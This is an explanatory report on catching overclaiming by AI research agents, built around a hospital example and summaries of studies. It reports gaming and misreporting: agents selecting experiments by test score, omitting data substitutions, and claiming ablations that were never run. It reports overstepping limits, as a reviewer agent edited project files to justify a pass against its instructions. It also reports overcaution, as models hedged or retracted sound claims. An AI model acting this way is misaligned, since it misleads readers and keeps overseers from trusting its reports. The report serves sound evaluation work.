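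To check whether AI agents used test data in training, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect model should have scored only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the agent had used the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97–100% in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the data with its own or used only part of them, not because it had used the test labels. Its papers sometimes didn't mention these changes to the data.

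Luo and colleagues tested whether two AI agents would report the more flattering of two equally valid metrics. They planted errors in the test labels to make one metric look worse, and varied which metric that was and which came first in the instructions. When the metric based on shapes came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether it looked better or worse. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both metrics and sometimes substituted one of its own. Neither agent seemed to choose the more flattering metric.

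Luo and colleagues tested whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory select experiments by their test scores. Each agent chose among five finished experiments. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. (Validation data are for choosing between versions of a model.) If the agents had ignored test scores, their choices would not have changed. But The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation scores to choosing it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

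The last result is the most relevant to overclaiming, because a score that helped select an experiment tends to be too high. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But anyone who buys a research agent could repeat the tests on it.

In the comparison with and without logs, an LLM judge looked for these four failures. Its accuracy varied by failure (guessing would be right about half the time).

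| Failure | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code | Clean projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Using test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Reporting the flattering metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selecting by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

Access to the logs and code made every failure easier to detect. The gain was largest for the use of test data in training, but Luo and colleagues had planted that failure by editing the code and logs. If they left the papers unchanged, a judge with only the paper could do no better than guess. The gain for selection by test score may be more informative, because the agents did this themselves.

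The false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. Overall, the judge caught 78% of the failures and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. If only 100 of 1,000 projects contained a particular failure, the judge would flag about 78 of those 100 and 270 of the 900 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. The judge ran on an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer one might do better. Even so, someone should check the log entry behind a flag before the paper is rejected.

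### Running the code during review

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a reviewing agent based on Claude Code that runs a project's code as well as reading it. It works through a checklist that includes whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether each block of code runs, and whether a fresh session can repeat the experiment without seeing the report. They used it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by human researchers. Three researchers divided up the same projects and filled in the same checklist by hand.

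MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the human reviewers found, and it reported 51 that they had missed. It usually took under half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human-written one, while people needed 2.2 hours on average. One overclaim it caught was in a report on how a model works out which person a sentence refers to. The agent that wrote it had identified the parts supposedly responsible and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. But on that agent's own test, those parts retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than retaining none of it.

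Reports can also describe experiments that were never run. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes an agent that claimed to have run ablations that were not in its code. A reviewer who asks for the command behind each ablation would discover this quickly.

Code can also clear an agent of suspicion. One human reviewer criticised an agent for switching models without giving a reason, but the code showed that the agent switched only if the original model failed to load.

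Bai and colleagues also tested the reviewer when it could not run code and had only the final report. Its agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%, mainly because it marked too many items as failed. Some of this drop was inevitable, because a reviewer that cannot run code cannot reliably judge whether the code runs.

The paper's headline failure rates also need careful interpretation. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but some items concern tidiness, such as whether a block of code repeats an earlier one, and agents often fixed a crash in the next block. A project also failed an item if any of three automated reviews marked it as failed, which raises the failure rates. The 51 extra failures have better support, since human reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, though these reviewers belonged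 to the team that built it.

Early versions of the automated reviewer sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked all changes. When an agent checks a reproduction command, it is safer to give it a copy of the files and compare the copy with the original afterwards.

### Contracts for each stage of the work

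These reviews take place after the agent has finished, when a missing experiment may be hard to add. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent, Xcientist, that must meet requirements as it works. Each stage of its experiments has a validation contract, which lists the goal, the files the agent may read, the folders it may write to, the outputs it must produce, and the condition for moving on. A worker agent does the task, and a separate validator then inspects the files. A written progress report does not count as evidence, and the validator sends the work back if the files do not meet the contract.

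The contracts cover much of what a reproduction command needs:

- The code may not rely on files outside its own project folder, so it does not work only on the agent's machine.
- The coding stage ends with a run of the full experiment on the real data.
- The baseline and the new method must both leave result files.
- The code must include a way to turn off each component of the method, and the agent must run one ablation for each.

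In the hospital example, the last requirement would make the agent run the missing ablation, with the longer training but without the notes.

If Xcientist runs out of attempts, it must record that as the reason it stopped, so that unfinished work does not look complete. This matters because contracts do not guarantee that every test is run. In a project on memory for language models, the final system scored 0.391 for answer quality, up from 0.306, and used 64% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Some of the ablations were unavailable, so Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to the whole system and not to particular components.

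A contract can also require a test whose result is hard to interpret. In a traffic-forecasting project, removing one component changed the average error by 0.0019, which Wang and colleagues took as little evidence that the component helped. Removing its replacement increased the error by 0.0042, and they kept the replacement, partly because it also helped when data were missing. Both changes are small, so interpreting them requires knowing how much the error varies between random seeds. A good contract would ask for that variation and say in advance how large a difference must be to count as evidence that a component helps.

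### Claim drift and the audit of Xcientist

The traffic project began with the kind of mistake these records are meant to expose. The plan was to add corrections to an existing model's forecasts, but the agent's first version replaced the model entirely. Any score from that version would have measured the replacement, even if the paper described the method as an addition.

Wang and colleagues call such problems claim drift, which they define as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the agent presents as supported and the evidence it cites. They look for three kinds of mismatch:

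- A cited source does not support the idea attributed to it.
- The code that ran does not match the method in the paper.
- The experiments do not justify the conclusion, for example because the paper credits one component with the improvement of the whole system.

The third kind includes most overclaiming. A change of plan is not drift if the agent updates the paper to match.

To measure drift, Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract the main claims from each system's projects and look for evidence in the saved files. Each claim was supported, drifted (the evidence contradicted it) or unverifiable (the evidence was missing). The audit's claim drift rate is:

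(drifted + unverifiable) / all claims checked

The name "drift rate" is misleading, because a system can have a high rate without a single confirmed mismatch. On the memory project, for example, all 16 of InternAgent-1.5's claims about its implementation were unverifiable, so its rate was 100%.

The audit compared Xcientist with three other research agents on three projects, checking for each kind of mismatch separately. Xcientist had the lowest mismatch rate in all nine comparisons, between 3.6% and 16.7%. The total counts show where this advantage came from. The last two columns come from an expanded review, in which GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence about the 198 initially unverifiable claims.

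| System | Claims checked | Drifted at first | Unverifiable at first | Drifted after expanded review | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7%) | 4 (1%) | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50%) | 9 (8%) | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (59%) | 16 (14%) | 9 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (42%) | 23 (19%) | 7 |

(A claim can count more than once if the audit checked it for more than one kind of mismatch.)

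In the first audit, Xcientist's confirmed drift was about as common as EvoScientist's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of Xcientist's advantage came from having fewer unverifiable claims. The expanded review makes Xcientist look better because many of the other systems' mismatches had been counted as unverifiable.

The expanded review also shows that a missing record is weak evidence of a false claim. Of the 172 unverifiable claims from the other three systems, 113 turned out to be supported and 34 had drifted. It is better to ask the agent for the missing file and withhold the claim until it arrives than to treat the claim as false.

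The table should not be read as a ranking of honesty, for several reasons. Xcientist's developers ran the audit, and it covered only three projects. The audit tested each system on its own claims, and Xcientist had about three times as many as any other system. If many of these were easy to support, they would lower its rate. Xcientist's records also suit this kind of audit, since the same team designed both. Finally, the audit compared whole systems, so it cannot show whether the contracts made the difference.

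People reviewed 20 of the automated audit's verdicts and kept 14. They changed the other six to "supported", in five cases because they had found run records or results missing from the audit's evidence. The audit may therefore exaggerate the number of problems, but 20 selected cases are too few to tell whether this affected some systems more than others.

### Errors that survive a successful rerun

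With good records, a reviewer can find overclaims that would be invisible in the paper, but someone still has to look for them. The human reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study had the code and reran the experiments, but they still missed problems that the automated reviewer found. The automated reviewer missed 20 problems that the humans found. In one of those, an agent reported that part of a network contributed +0.13 to performance across a whole set of tasks. The figure was real and reproducible, but it came only from the translation task.

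A rerun can repeat an honest error, such as including some patients in both the training and held-out records. When The AI Scientist v2 substituted its own data and scored 100%, rerunning its code would probably have given 100% again. A successful rerun could make such results more convincing, because people may take "reproducible" to mean "correct".

Once a rerun succeeds, the hospital should therefore review the code. Someone who understands the data should check how the agent split them, which patients it excluded and what it compared. The hospital should then check whether the gain remains under other reasonable choices, such as training on earlier years and testing on later ones, or keeping all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split. If the notes help only with one way of splitting the data, the paper should include that limitation.

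## Labelling uncertainty and matching wording to evidence

The hospital's agent can overstate a conclusion even when the table is correct and the commands reproduce it. The third safeguard therefore requires the interpreter to state how uncertain each main conclusion is. "Uncertain" has several meanings, and readers easily mistake a figure for one kind of uncertainty as a figure for another.

### One sentence, three labels

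A main conclusion needs a label for each of these:

- Spread is how much a measured number varies when something incidental changes, such as the random seed. The label gives the size of the variation, what caused it and the number of runs.
- Confidence is the probability that the claim is true. The label is a percentage, along with an observation that would settle the question.
- Basis is how the interpreter arrived at the claim. The label is "measured" if the result is in the metric table, "inferred" if the claim follows from measured results plus an assumption, and "conjectured" if no run tested it.

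Suppose the agent writes, "The notes make predictions more accurate for this hospital's patients." The labels might be:

| Label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Spread | Mean gain of 1.2 points; standard deviation across five seeds of 0.5 points with the notes and 0.2 without |
| Confidence | 75% that the model with notes will be more accurate on next year's patients |
| Basis | Inferred from runs 1–10, assuming that next year's patients resemble the held-out ones |

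The 75% is invented, but a similar figure would be reasonable. A different thousand patients might have given a smaller gain or none. A reader who saw only the spread across seeds might still consider the gain certain, because in the metric table the worst seed with the notes beat the best seed without them.

A claim's basis depends on its wording as well as on the runs behind it. "Mean accuracy on the held-out patients was 1.2 points higher" is measured. If the agent adds "because nurses notice warning signs that other records miss", that explanation is a conjecture until someone runs an ablation that tests it. It should go in a separate sentence, because attaching it to a measured result makes it look better supported than it is.

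None of the labels can replace the others. If some patients are in both the training and the held-out records, all five seeds may show a gain that doesn't exist. Conversely, when Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset, an agent chose it anyway. The answer matched the textbooks, so high confidence would have been fair, but the label "measured" would have been false.

*DualStake* (2026) applies a similar separation to deep research agents, training them to state one confidence for the evidence they have found and another for the answer they draw from it. A reader can then tell whether a doubtful answer comes from poor sources or from a weak inference.

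### Scoring confidence labels

One false claim labelled 90% doesn't prove the label wrong, because about one in ten such claims should be false, so testing the labels takes many claims. For an interpreter to be calibrated, in the words of *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), "among predictions assigned confidence p, roughly a fraction p should be correct".

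The Brier score measures how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. It is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25.

Suppose the hospital's agent labels 20 claims 90%, and 14 of them hold:

- Each claim that held contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, for a total of 0.14.
- Each claim that failed contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 4.86.
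- The Brier score is (0.14 + 4.86) / 20 = 0.25.

The agent would have done just as well by saying 50% every time. If each claim had really had a 90% chance of holding, and the claims were independent, 14 or fewer would have held only about 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Bad luck could easily have explained a result of 17. A typical report has only a handful of main conclusions, so the hospital would need to pool several reports by the same agent before judging its labels.

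With hindsight, a label of 70% on all 20 claims would have scored 0.21 and been perfectly calibrated, but nearly useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated without showing which predictions are more likely to be correct. Suppose instead that the agent had given 90% to 12 claims, of which 11 held, and 40% to the other 8, of which 3 held. The score would have been 0.14, and the hospital would have known which claims to double-check.

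An interpreter can also improve its score by filling the report with claims that are almost certain to be true. The hospital should therefore choose which conclusions get a label, and it should require claims that can be checked by observation, unlike "the notes are valuable", which nobody can score.

### How far to trust a model's percentages

The best recent test on research problems comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability, then spent up to three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The team excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. For the other 87, the probabilities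 implied about 54 solutions, but the model found 9.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Settling nine open conjectures is impressive, but the model's probability labels were very inaccurate. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than saying 50% every time. Saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09, although nobody knew the success rate beforehand. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often treated a plausible first step as a full proof. It reduced the problem it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities and then could not prove them.

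The probability labels were more useful for ranking problems than for estimating the chance of solving them. When one solved and one unsolved problem were picked at random, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. With only nine solved problems, the size of this advantage is uncertain.

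The list contains only problems the model gave a good chance of success, so the study can't show how accurate its forecasts are for problems it rates as likely failures. This selection doesn't excuse the high numbers, because a calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions still come true 70% of the time if it leaves out everything below 50%. A better objection is that the model was forecasting future success, whereas an agent that has finished an analysis has more evidence and may label its uncertainty more accurately.

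Broader tests suggest that calibration depends on task difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered study of commercial models on a variety of tasks. On average, the models were more confident than accurate. The gap was larger on hard tasks, while on the easiest ones they were underconfident. Research consists mostly of hard tasks, where overconfidence is worst.

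The same label can also mean different things from different models. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) had two models rate their confidence in answers about water science and engineering. GLM-4-32B was right 74.4% of the time when it rated its confidence 5, but only 34.8% of the time when it rated it 4. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was underconfident at its lower ratings. Both models are old now, but the hospital still shouldn't take an agent's percentages literally before the agent has a track record. Until then, they can help decide which claims to check first. Once there is a track record, the hospital can use it to correct the percentages. For example, if the agent's 90% claims hold 70% of the time, such claims should be labelled 70% in the next report.

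### Scoring the wording against the evidence

It may take a year to find out whether the hospital's 75% claim holds. A reviewer can compare the wording with the evidence as soon as there is a draft, and RIGOURATE automates this comparison. James and colleagues built it from 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference:

1. Eight language models read the abstracts and introductions and voted on which sentences were the authors' own claims. This gave 10,641 claims.
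2. The models then searched the rest of each paper for text, tables and figures that support each claim.
3. They scored how far each claim's wording exceeds that evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They did this from the paper alone and again with each of its peer reviews. The average is the reference score for the test claims.
4. James and colleagues trained smaller models to find the evidence and predict the score, with a short justification.

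Training raised the best small model's agreement with the reference scores from 0.32 to 0.58, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The best untrained models, some of them much larger, reached 0.49. The small model did better when it was given the figures as well as the text, and its scores differed from the reference scores by 0.15 on average.

The team wrote several versions of a claim from a real paper, keeping the evidence the same, to test whether wording alone affects the model's response. The paper is about how embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent sentences, change during training.

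| Claim, in shortened form | Score |
|---|---|
| We formally prove that the embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| The embeddings consistently move inward, which clarifies under-represented regions | 0.6 |
| The embeddings move towards the origin, and more areas are now better defined | 0.2 |
| Our observations suggest that this movement is one of several dynamics at work | 0.1 |

The first version's score is appropriate because the paper contains experiments but no formal proof. The typical error is 0.15, so the difference between the last two scores means little. The example is also easy, because phrases like "formally prove" make the answer obvious.

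A list of forbidden words would not achieve the same thing. The more overstated claims in the dataset used words such as "fully", "completely" and "guaranteed" more often, but words such as "show" and "demonstrate" slightly less often. An agent that replaces "demonstrates" with "suggests" may therefore leave the exaggeration in place.

The scores also need caution, because language models produced the reference scores and the human check covered only 30 claims. Agreement between the automated scores and two human evaluators was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system also analyses only the paper, so it would count a misattributed number as evidence. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for closer human review, not for rejection.

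More fundamentally, the scale does not penalize saying too little. The best-scoring claim in the table, that something is "one of several dynamics", is so weak that it hardly matters whether it is true. An agent rewarded only for low overstatement scores could do well by claiming almost nothing.

### When caution goes too far

Some models already lean that way. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, a study from October 2026, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT. It asked 12 models to revise each paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review". The models saw only the paragraph and a note on where it came from. Another language model then gave every sentence one of seven labels:

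| Label | What the sentence does | Ungrounded qualification? |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | Says what the results do not establish, or how to read them | Yes |
| Ungrounded doubt | Raises a limitation that is not in the source | Yes |
| Grounded limitation | States a limitation or bad result that is in the source | No |
| Generic scope | Restricts a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them | Yes |
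| Future work | Proposes further research | No |
| Claim | States a result or interpretation without any of the above | No |
| Other | Gives background or describes the method | No |

It also recorded whether the model kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped each of the authors' claims in the new version, or limited it to the settings tested. The table gives results for six of the models, with weakened and limited claims both counted as softened.

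| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

"Ungrounded" here means only that the paragraph the model saw doesn't support the doubt, so the doubt could still be valid. To check, two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers, using rewrites from a stronger prompt that asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students thought that 48 of 58 claims had changed, and they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They judged all changes to claims they both considered overstated or contradicted to be warranted, and all changes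 to claims they both considered supported to be unnecessary, though there were only four of the latter.

The extra qualifications did worse. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. So GPT-6 Astra corrected real overclaims and added padding in the same rewrites. It also made some claims worse. One paper concluded that the plain-language summaries in the journal eLife simplify more than others, and its readability scores confirmed this, but the rewrite said that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

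The number of added qualifications depended heavily on the instruction. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model added more qualifications than the authors had. GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as under the standard review prompt when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of review, and about half as many when asked to state each claim "as strongly as the evidence warrants". The latter wording did not help GPT-5.5, but the hospital should probably use it anyway because it makes clear to the agent that a claim can be too weak as well as too strong.

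Repeated self-review made the paragraphs worse. Three GPT models criticised and then revised their own paragraphs, without being able to run new experiments. After one round, they had retracted 11–25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two or three times their original length.

AI reviewers scored this style higher, giving GPT-6 Astra's cautious rewrites 1.2 points more out of ten than its polished ones. When the researchers deleted only the qualifications from four models' rewrites, the overall score fell by 0.8 points on average. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, because the deletions shortened the text by about a fifth. Language models were also the judges in K-Bench and the smoothing study, so the low overclaiming rates of OpenAI's recent models there might partly come from qualifications that improve a judge's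 rating without informing a reader, though neither study tested this.

Four PhD students read 20 paragraphs, each in either the polished or the cautious version. They found the cautious versions harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7 for ease), although the AI reviewers had rated the same style as clearer. The students also thought the authors sounded less certain in the cautious versions (3.4 against 4.4 out of 5). All four answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether caution helped or hurt understanding.

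This is also almost the only evidence on whether readers would use uncertainty labels, and it is limited. It suggests that people notice hedging and lower their estimate of the authors' confidence, but it can't show whether they would rely more on correct claims and less on false ones. A useful experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same agent-written report, label each conclusion for only one group, and count the false conclusions each group accepts.

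### Hedging and overclaiming in the same paper

A heavily hedged paper can still overclaim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives a clear example. In this two-paper test from July 2026, each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. The human authors scored the resulting papers as if for NeurIPS, on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa gave his agent's paper a 2 and Viet Nguyen gave his a 1, both clear rejections.

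Africa's complaint about dense, hedged prose and Nguyen's about a "huge leap" concerned different papers, but Nguyen's review describes both faults in one paper. His agent had to design an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm was supposed to use signals from inside the model to detect when its accuracy drops on new data. The agent's main findings included the claim that no such signal could work, and Nguyen called the reasoning "proof by example". He also praised the paper's honesty and said that it did an excellent job of "stating (sometimes overstating) every single limitation".

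The two faults can coexist because a caveat weakens only the claim it applies to. Ten careful sentences about dataset size do not weaken a headline claim that something is "impossible". They may even make that claim more convincing, since a reader who sees so many caveats could assume that the main claim was worded just as carefully.

The agent's final AI review had warned that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is almost the same as Nguyen's objection. But the AI reviews listed fatal problems next to minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They usually responded to serious criticism by narrowing claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the experiments. The AI review of the other paper criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

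Two papers can't show how common this combination is. Both reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. But one clear case is enough to show that counting hedges is a bad way to check for overclaiming, so someone has to go through the main claims one at a time.

### Telling a useful label from a blanket caveat

A blanket caveat such as "These findings should be interpreted with caution" fits almost any paper, so it gives the reader no information about this one. If a caveat would still make sense in a different paper, the agent should delete it or make it specific. In the hospital's case, a specific version might be, "The model with notes also trained for longer, so the extra training may explain some of the gain." This sentence applies to one claim, gives a reason for doubt and implies which run would settle it.

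Useful labels also differ between claims. An agent that attaches "may" to every claim is like a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every day. Its labels might be right on average, but the reader still has to work out which claims are well supported.

Nguyen's case shows how little text this takes. "None of the six statistics we designed beat methods that ignore the model's internals" is a measured result, and Nguyen, who has worked on the problem, thought it was correct. "No such statistic exists" is a conjecture, and six failures are weak support for it. If the agent had put the first sentence in the introduction and either labelled the second as a conjecture or left it out, it would have answered Nguyen's most serious objection. The paper might still have been rejected, because he also found little new in it.

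The labels should sit beside the claim wherever it appears, including the abstract, because many readers never reach the limitations section. The hospital should ask for them only on conclusions that someone might act on, because demanding all three on every sentence would produce the kind of text that Africa struggled to read.

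## Giving interpretation and grading to different parties

The hospital's agent writes both the conclusions and the labels beside them. If it concludes that nurses' notes improve predictions, it will probably also judge its 75% fair and its list of important limitations complete. The fourth safeguard therefore has a separate party judge the conclusions. This could be the same model in a new conversation, a model from another company or an outside committee, and each guards against different errors.

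### What can be separated

| What to separate | Hospital example | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | The same model grades the paper in a new conversation | The grader does not start from the agent's earlier reasoning | It has the same blind spots |
| Model | A model from another company grades the paper | Shared blind spots, and a preference for its own style | Both models may believe the same plausible falsehood |
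| Access to evidence | The grader opens the logs and recalculates the results | Errors that leave no trace in the paper | The grader may misread the evidence |
| Reward | The grader gains nothing if the paper passes | A motive to be lenient | Honest mistakes |
| Authority to accept | The agent cannot declare its own work finished | Self-approval | A poor grader can approve poor work |

A system can have some of these separations without the others. The AI reviewers in Jr. AI Scientist, for example, were separate from the agent that wrote the paper but saw only the drafts. Xcientist's validators inspect the files and can send work back.

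### Precedents in human science

Physicists who measure a well-known quantity are tempted to search for errors when their result looks odd and to stop when it looks right. In a blind analysis, software adds a secret number to the result. The team settles every correction and error estimate while seeing only the shifted value, so they can't adjust the method to suit the real result. They then remove the secret number and publish the result, whatever it is.

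The same idea works for written conclusions. In a Finnish trial of knee surgery published in 2013, the writing committee first saw results for "treatment A" and "treatment B". They wrote one interpretation that assumed A was the real operation and another that assumed it was the sham, and only then learned which was which. The hospital could easily do the same by having the script that fills the metric table label the two models A and B, and having a new session of the agent write a conclusion for each possibility. This seems not to have been tested with research agents, but Zhang and Li's agents followed reversed data far more often when codes replaced the gene names.

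Large clinical trials often give the interim results to an independent committee. The committee can see which treatment is doing better, while the investigators cannot, and it recommends whether to continue. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent deaths. By 1989, 7.7% of the patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial on the committee's advice. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a grader that checked only that effect would have passed them.

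Registered reports change what authors get rewarded for. A journal reviews the question and methods before the study begins and commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

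The comparison was not randomised. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. But even in the registered reports of original research, the results supported only about half of the hypotheses. Differences in topic are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because hardly any field's hypotheses could be right 96% of the time. The hospital can make a similar commitment by agreeing in advance to accept a sound report even if the notes turn out to be useless.

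### Agents that decide when they are finished

Most research agents lack even the simplest of these arrangements. In *Into the Unknown*, where most papers failed the integrity check, the agents reviewed their own work. Whenever an agent ended its session, Lee and colleagues relaunched it in the same workspace and had it assess what was there. This repeated for up to five rounds, or until the agent judged its submission complete. Each relaunch started a new session, but the same model still decided whether to accept the work.

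The benchmark's judge found that only one of the 135 submissions contained everything the task required. In 128, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, were missing or inadequate. The standard is strict, since one missing item is enough to fail. Self-review may have helped somewhat, because Lee and colleagues added the extra rounds after early agents kept stopping with unfinished work, and they did not report results without them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that the completion check failed to run much more often for some Claude-based agents than for others, so not all agents had the same chance to review.

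Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs. In 58 they found what they call lenient self-verification, in which an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5's completion check counted only the experiments in its own faulty launch script. In 34 runs, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but recorded it or settled for less instead of fixing it. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method missed a target and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials, but wrote the paper anyway. That is a failure to finish the task, but not an overclaim if the paper reports the shortfall. A separate grader is most useful when the agent has not noticed the problem.

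Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, came to a similar view after examining 800 runs by eight combinations of model and software. Their agents also finished by reviewing their own reports. They conclude that agents do not reliably check their reports against their results and revise them when the two disagree. They attribute this failure to the models because it appeared in all eight combinations. However, six of the eight used the same software, Claude Code, and the study did not test whether a different arrangement would have fixed the problem.

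### Changing only the grader

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, kept the agent the same and changed only the grader. Their July 2026 experiment is a preliminary pilot, and its task is not scientific. The agent edited a website's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features: the presence of a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator, and Park and Choi tested this before every run.

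In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and a grader decided whether to keep it. Park and Choi compared three graders:

- Self-report accepted any change for which the agent had edited files and given a reason. In practice, it accepted everything.
- An LLM judge, stronger than the agent, read the full text of the pages, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions. It did not see the number of sign-ups.
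- Measured outcome accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

Each grader had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but 56% of the changes produced none.

| Grader | Changes accepted (of 18) | Accepted changes that did not help | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
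| LLM judge | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured outcome | 8 | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All runs ended well above the starting average of 33.3 sign-ups, because the pages had obvious faults that the agent fixed early. Under self-report, the agent then kept adding plausible features, such as customer testimonials, that drove people away.

The judge did only slightly better than accepting everything. It kept five of the eight changes that helped and four of the ten that did not. Those four all reduced sign-ups, so 44% of the changes it accepted were regressions. In one case it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, and sign-ups fell by 23. With only nine accepted changes, the 95% interval for the 44% runs from about 14% to 79%, even if the changes are treated as independent.

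Park and Choi then gave the same graders a task in which success was visible on the page. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on this task, though half of the changes accepted by self-report still achieved nothing. In an earlier version of the test, 17% of the judge's acceptances were wrong, but that version cut off part of its input and did not show it the changes or its past verdicts. This control task is the most convincing part of the study because it shows that the judge graded accurately when it had the evidence.

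The size of the gap on the original task means little, because Park and Choi built a simulator in which decorative additions usually hurt, and the judge had no way to learn how much. They argue that real websites are similar, since by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail when companies test them. They also redefined a failed change after drafting the study plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and none of the graders accepted any of those. The new definition, which also counts harmful changes, is more sensible, and they disclose the switch.

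Measured outcomes can also be misleading. The judge once rejected removing an email-verification step because doing so would only bring in unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted the rejection as a mistake because sign-ups would have risen by 7, but many website owners would agree with the judge.

A research paper contains both kinds of task. A competent grader with access to the logs can check whether the hospital's agent ran five seeds. Checking whether the notes help because nurses notice warning signs requires the right ablation. A grader without that ablation is in the same position as the judge that could not see the sign-ups, and should say that it cannot tell.

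In research, a grader should also base acceptance on whether the conclusion matches the result, whether that result is positive or negative. If it accepted only improvements, it would reject every honest negative result, and the hospital would end up with the one-sided literature that registered reports were meant to prevent.

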